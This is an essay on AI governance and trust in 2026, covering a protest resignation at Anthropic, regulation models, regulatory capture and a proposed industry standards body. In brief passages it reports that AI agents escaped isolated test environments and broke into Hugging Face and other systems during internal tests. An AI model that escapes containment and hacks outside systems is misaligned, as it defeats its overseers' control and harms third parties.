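Jacob Coxon went further when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes his long public post, in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". Public attention to AI risk surged over the following days,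 according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), although calls for a slowdown from several chief executives also contributed.

Two Anthropic employees publicly confirmed parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI do what people intend. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

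Their posts show that Anthropic's staff can say alarming things about AI in public, which is to the company's credit. But these employees confirmed that the technology is dangerous, as Amodei himself says, and did not endorse Coxon's charge that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. Stronger evidence of the company's tolerance would be an employee keeping their job after arguing publicly that it should stop training its next model.

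Coxon's resignation is stronger evidence of his sincerity than a signature would be, since he presumably gave up pay and future shares about ten weeks before Anthropic went public, but it doesn't show that he was right. People who resign in protest are unrepresentative of a company's staff because they disagreed most. Those who stay are unrepresentative too, since they include people the company has persuaded and people who would lose a lot of money by leaving.

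### Working inside a company or outside it

People who fear AI have long disagreed about whether to work for the companies that build it. Someone inside can improve the safety research, see problems early and object before a decision is final. If everyone who worried about the dangers refused to join, the people training the models would on average worry less. Even Samin says that Anthropic softened its opposition to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, after staff pushed back. An Anthropic employee disputes much of his account of the lobbying.

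The argument against joining is that employees strengthen the company and lend it credibility, whatever their intentions. They may also have little influence. Most safety-minded staff are busy with their own projects and would need a lot of time to learn enough about, say, a state bill to challenge their leaders on it. Their influence may shrink further as the company grows. Former employees and others familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. And insiders don't always push in the direction critics would like. Karnofsky's influence inside Anthropic, for example, helped to remove the commitment to pause.

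Much of this disagreement depends on how likely people think a catastrophe is. One reader of Samin's post, who had changed sides, explained that if the risk is fairly low, Anthropic has done a lot of good by showing that a leading model can also be well behaved. If the risk is high, the reader said, this hardly matters, because Anthropic has helped speed up a race that everyone should be stopping. Two people can therefore agree about how honest Anthropic is and still disagree about whether a friend should work there.

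Where people work also affects who believes them. Outsiders have good reason to believe an employee who reports something embarrassing about the company, and to discount one who defends it. A critic with no ties to the industry is more credible to sceptics, but a company can dismiss that critic as uninformed. Former employees have some of both advantages until their knowledge goes out of date. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to a protest of more than 100 people who wanted a ban on self-improving AI. Speaking there probably made him more credible to campaigners and less so to his former colleagues.

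Organizations that speak for a movement can lose its trust in the same way. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Some in that community make a similar complaint about the Center for AI Safety, saying that its name lets it speak for a field whose members can't check what it does.

Someone who joins a company can help outsiders keep trusting them by deciding in advance what would make them leave. One Anthropic employee, who joined in 2021, keeps a written list that includes a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about that policy, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. It is sensible to write the list early, because it is harder to be objective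 once more money is at stake.

But a list like this helps outsiders only if they can tell when the company has crossed a line, and most of the employee's list is private. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, a LessWrong member asked what would count as a wilful violation if the rewrite did not. Without an answer, outsiders can't infer much from the employee staying at the company.

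## How regulators rely on the companies they oversee

Unlike a critic, a regulator can demand documents, fine a company or take a product off the market. But it usually knows less about the product than the company does. For example, OpenAI staff saw agents escaping from isolated tests in May 2026, but officials had no reason to ask about it until the Hugging Face break-in in July.

A government that tried to check everything itself would need enough skilled testers to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed federal framework. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have to evaluate each leading model before release, but it could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if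 the centre had the staff and tools to finish on time. The deadline would also give companies a reason to answer the testers' questions slowly.

### Cooperate first, then escalate

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argue that regulators who don't know a company's motives should cooperate first, punish the company if it cheats, and go back to cooperating once it behaves. They argue that constant punishment makes companies that meant to obey resent being treated as criminals and stop volunteering information, while companies that care only about money take advantage of a regulator that only uses persuasion.

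Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite picture a regulator's responses as a pyramid. At the bottom, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails it sends a warning, then seeks fines, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Most cases should end with persuasion, because companies know the penalties can escalate. The regulator doesn't have to work out in advance whether a company is sincere, because it responds to what the company does.

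This works only if the regulator can detect cheating and companies believe it will punish them. Suppose a company saves $100 million a year by skipping safety tests. Once the regulator notices, the company has to run the tests and also pay $60 million a year for five years of close supervision. If the regulator notices after one year, the company has saved $100 million and pays $300 million. If the regulator takes six years, the company has saved $600 million and still pays only $300 million, so it has profited from cheating.

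A harsher penalty can make up for slow detection, but only if companies believe regulators will impose it. Few governments would shut down a company whose models their own hospitals and armed forces use. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend several penalties of increasing severity, because a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely use it. Even a believable penalty may not deter a company that expects to win the AI race before regulators impose it.

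A regulator that starts by cooperating also has to accept that some companies will cheat at least once. That is tolerable when a company files paperwork late, but not when its model could help someone cause an epidemic. For the most dangerous work, the regulator has reason to demand proof of safeguards before the company begins.

### What different governments take on trust

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on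 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

The US government has used both the bottom of the pyramid and something close to the top, with few visible steps in between. The June withdrawal shows companies that the government is willing to act, but they can't learn how to avoid the same treatment unless they know what triggered it.

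California relies more on disclosure. Its law SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for a leading developer. Officials also still depend on the company to recognise an incident and describe it fully. The state can also sue. The Los Angeles Times reported that on 16 November it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the company had endangered the public. A lawsuit lets the state demand internal records and question staff under oath, so it depends less on the company's word, but only after the harm has happened.

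The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion. If it stood to gain $1 billion by breaking the rules and saw a 50% chance of getting caught, the expected fine of $750 million would not deter it, but losing the European market might.

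| Regime | What officials can learn | What they take on trust | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US voluntary framework | How a model performs in the weeks before release | That the company submits the model, and releases the version it submitted | None in the framework, but export controls in practice |
| California | What companies publish and report, and more through a lawsuit | That the reports are complete | $1 million per violation of SB 53, or whatever a court orders |
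| European Union | What companies report and what the Commission finds by testing | That the company has not hidden something the Commission doesn't know to ask about | Fines of 3% of turnover and loss of market access |

The European Commission's powers over AI developers are still largely untried. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, in which case the Commission would have no authority over such tests.

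The planned investigations may also discourage disclosure if companies see that it leads straight to an investigation. The Commission can reduce this risk by punishing companies much more severely for incidents they conceal than for incidents they report promptly.

### What companies have to trust regulators with

A company that cooperates with a regulator may hand over security plans, unreleased models and evidence of its own mistakes. It has to trust officials to keep its secrets, treat it and its rivals alike, and not use the information for political revenge. Anthropic has particular reason to worry after its dispute with the Pentagon.

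The US government has made this trust harder to build by withholding details of its testing. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article on trust in AI, developers, Congress and American allies cannot judge whether the tests are useful, rigorous or fair. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

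Some secrecy is justified, because a developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass. But officials could keep the questions secret and still publish who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. This would help the public too, since even fewer Americans have confidence in their government to regulate AI than in companies to develop it responsibly.

### The September call for a slowdown

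On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed a three-step plan. In his later summary, companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI, and the United States would try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

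David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that "this is becoming a panic". On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), a voluntary safety pact that Trump called "almost a constitution". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. By early December Congress had passed no new law.

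Olson blames much of this on distrust. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley suspected that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies would preserve those companies' lead. Many businesses use cheaper open models, which anyone can download and modify, and the best of these are mostly Chinese. These businesses had reason to fear that a slowdown would lead to restrictions on those models. People who wanted oversight also disagreed about who could provide it, because sceptics considered the existing evaluators too close to the companies.

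Distrust is probably not the main reason the government did nothing. The administration argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, and Sacks thought the danger was exaggerated. Both objections would stand even if everyone believed Amodei was sincere. Distrust did more damage among people who accepted the danger, because it gave them a reason to fight over what to do about it.

Sacks's question is still a good one. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and an agreement among rivals to hold back might break competition law, but acting alone would be better evidence of sincerity than an essay. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve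 later models, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't see when training would otherwise have started, and rivals kept developing their models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. This supports Amodei's claim that only a law can slow everyone.

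Sacks distrusts AI companies' motives when they ask for rules, yet he would leave safety to them, and these views are hard to reconcile. He could answer that competitors and lawsuits keep companies honest, whereas a regulator under the companies' influence would protect them from both. That answer works better for faulty products than for catastrophes, since no company could pay for the damage from one.

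### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the firms it governs rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. The leading AI companies are proposing the rules.
2. The rules would burden their rivals more than themselves.
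3. The proposals therefore serve the leading companies.
4. The government should refuse proposals that serve the companies it would regulate.

The first premise, about who proposes the rules, is true of Amodei's essays and Anthropic's leaked draft bill, but not of every proposal. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. OpenAI supports it, but so do many safety advocates who trust OpenAI very little.

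*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's reply to Amodei's November essay, in which he argued for the second premise. He called the costs of compliance "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He is right that a fixed cost weighs more on a small company. If an audit costs $20 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it on the audit, while one with revenue of $100 million spends 20%.

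Lawmakers can avoid most of this by exempting small companies, as California did. Amodei's proposals concern frontier models, and a business that adapts an existing model for its accounts department is not building a frontier model. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones whose safeguards users can remove. Sacks's objection becomes stronger as a law covers more of those models.

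Exemptions don't help companies just behind the leaders. Amodei suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If everyone waits equally long, the leader stays ahead. But if self-improving AI would otherwise widen its lead each month, the wait helps the companies behind it. Amodei would also let an agency block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. The leader would usually be blocked first, though a challenger with a smaller safety team might be blocked for longer. Nobody can tell which effect would be larger without seeing the thresholds.

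Anthropic's leaked bill and Amodei's November essay differ so much that we need to ask separately whether each serves the companies. In the table, the material on the bill comes from Stanciuc, and most of the material on the essay comes from Parekh's *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026).

| | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests models | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department, and whom the developer may pay | Government agencies, or third parties they license |
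| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it | The government, which could also stop a training run |
| On what grounds | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Dangerous capabilities without matching safeguards |
| State laws | The bill would override some of them | States could go further in most areas |

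Safety advocates attacked the bill for doing too little. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI notes that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does find the bill better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

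Sacks suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that are too heavy for everyone else, while the safety advocates suspect it of wanting rules that are too light for itself. Both could be right about the same law. A bill that made every developer pay for audits but left the government almost unable to stop a dangerous model would raise rivals' costs without restraining the leaders much. The capture argument predicts that combination, so the leaked bill fits the argument better than the November essay does.

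Another explanation for the bill's weakness, Hashim thinks, is that Anthropic wants to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch" that has targeted it. A requirement to go to court would have made the June withdrawal harder to impose, but it would also protect a model that really was dangerous. Safety advocates came to trust Anthropic less because of the bill, which grew out of the company's distrust of the government.

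Amodei's essay asks for much more. Parekh describes the proposed power to block training as close to "a license to train", and adds that Amodei doesn't want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. Amodei wants a defined administrative process, rather than court petitions, to prevent arbitrary decisions. A company that only wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for all this. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic, and if Amodei expected Congress to refuse, he risked little by asking. Anthropic's next draft bill will be better evidence of what the company wants, because lawmakers could pass it.

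The last premise, that rules that serve the companies should be refused, is the weakest. A rule can serve both a company and the public, as when a careful airline supports strict inspections that its careless rivals dread. Companies and investors can also benefit from a lack of rules. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that venture capitalists and founders at a technology gathering in San Francisco in October were delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. If benefiting companies were enough to discredit a policy, the lack of rules would be discredited too.

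A lawmaker can ask of each provision whether someone with no stake in the company would want it. Such a person would readily support mandatory reporting of serious incidents, but not letting a developer pay an evaluator that certified itself. Ayres and Braithwaite also suggest letting public interest groups see what the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies and sue if it fails to enforce the law. These groups could expose a deal that was too favourable to a company, though AI companies would object to sharing secrets with their critics, and people would have to ask who funded the groups.

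### A standards body modelled on finance

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and by September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one that would test advanced models before release, as Rubio-Licht reports. FINRA is a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes rules, inspects firms, and can fine or expel them. Fees from its member firms fund most of this work.

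An industry-funded body like FINRA can pay for expertise that a government agency struggles to hire, and can update its rules faster than Congress can. Federal law requires nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public to join FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. If AI companies funded a similar body without this legal backing, a member could leave when it disliked a finding. Olson cites Meta's "largely toothless" Oversight Board as a warning about self-regulation in technology.

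The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes that Congress fill this gap by authorising the body, probably under the Commerce Department, to certify evaluators and enforce standards. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but a bill would still need Trump's signature.

Even with legal backing, an AI body could depend more on each member's money than FINRA, its counterpart in finance, does. FINRA oversees thousands of firms and can expel one without endangering its budget. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, so each might supply a fifth of an AI body's income. The institute suggests that, with so few companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than newly formed private assessors. A fixed levy that members could not withhold would reduce the financial pressure, but the body would still depend heavily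 on a few companies for skilled staff.

Musk has suggested that companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. Rivals have the skill and a strong motive to find faults. They also have a motive to learn trade secrets and to exaggerate the faults they find, so a neutral body would have to repeat the important tests.

FINRA's record also shows the danger of giving such a body too narrow a remit. It inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud, partly because he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA did not oversee. An AI body that only tested models just before release could similarly miss incidents that happen earlier, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. It would need the right to inspect how companies train and use unreleased models, and a rule requiring companies to report incidents involving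 those models.
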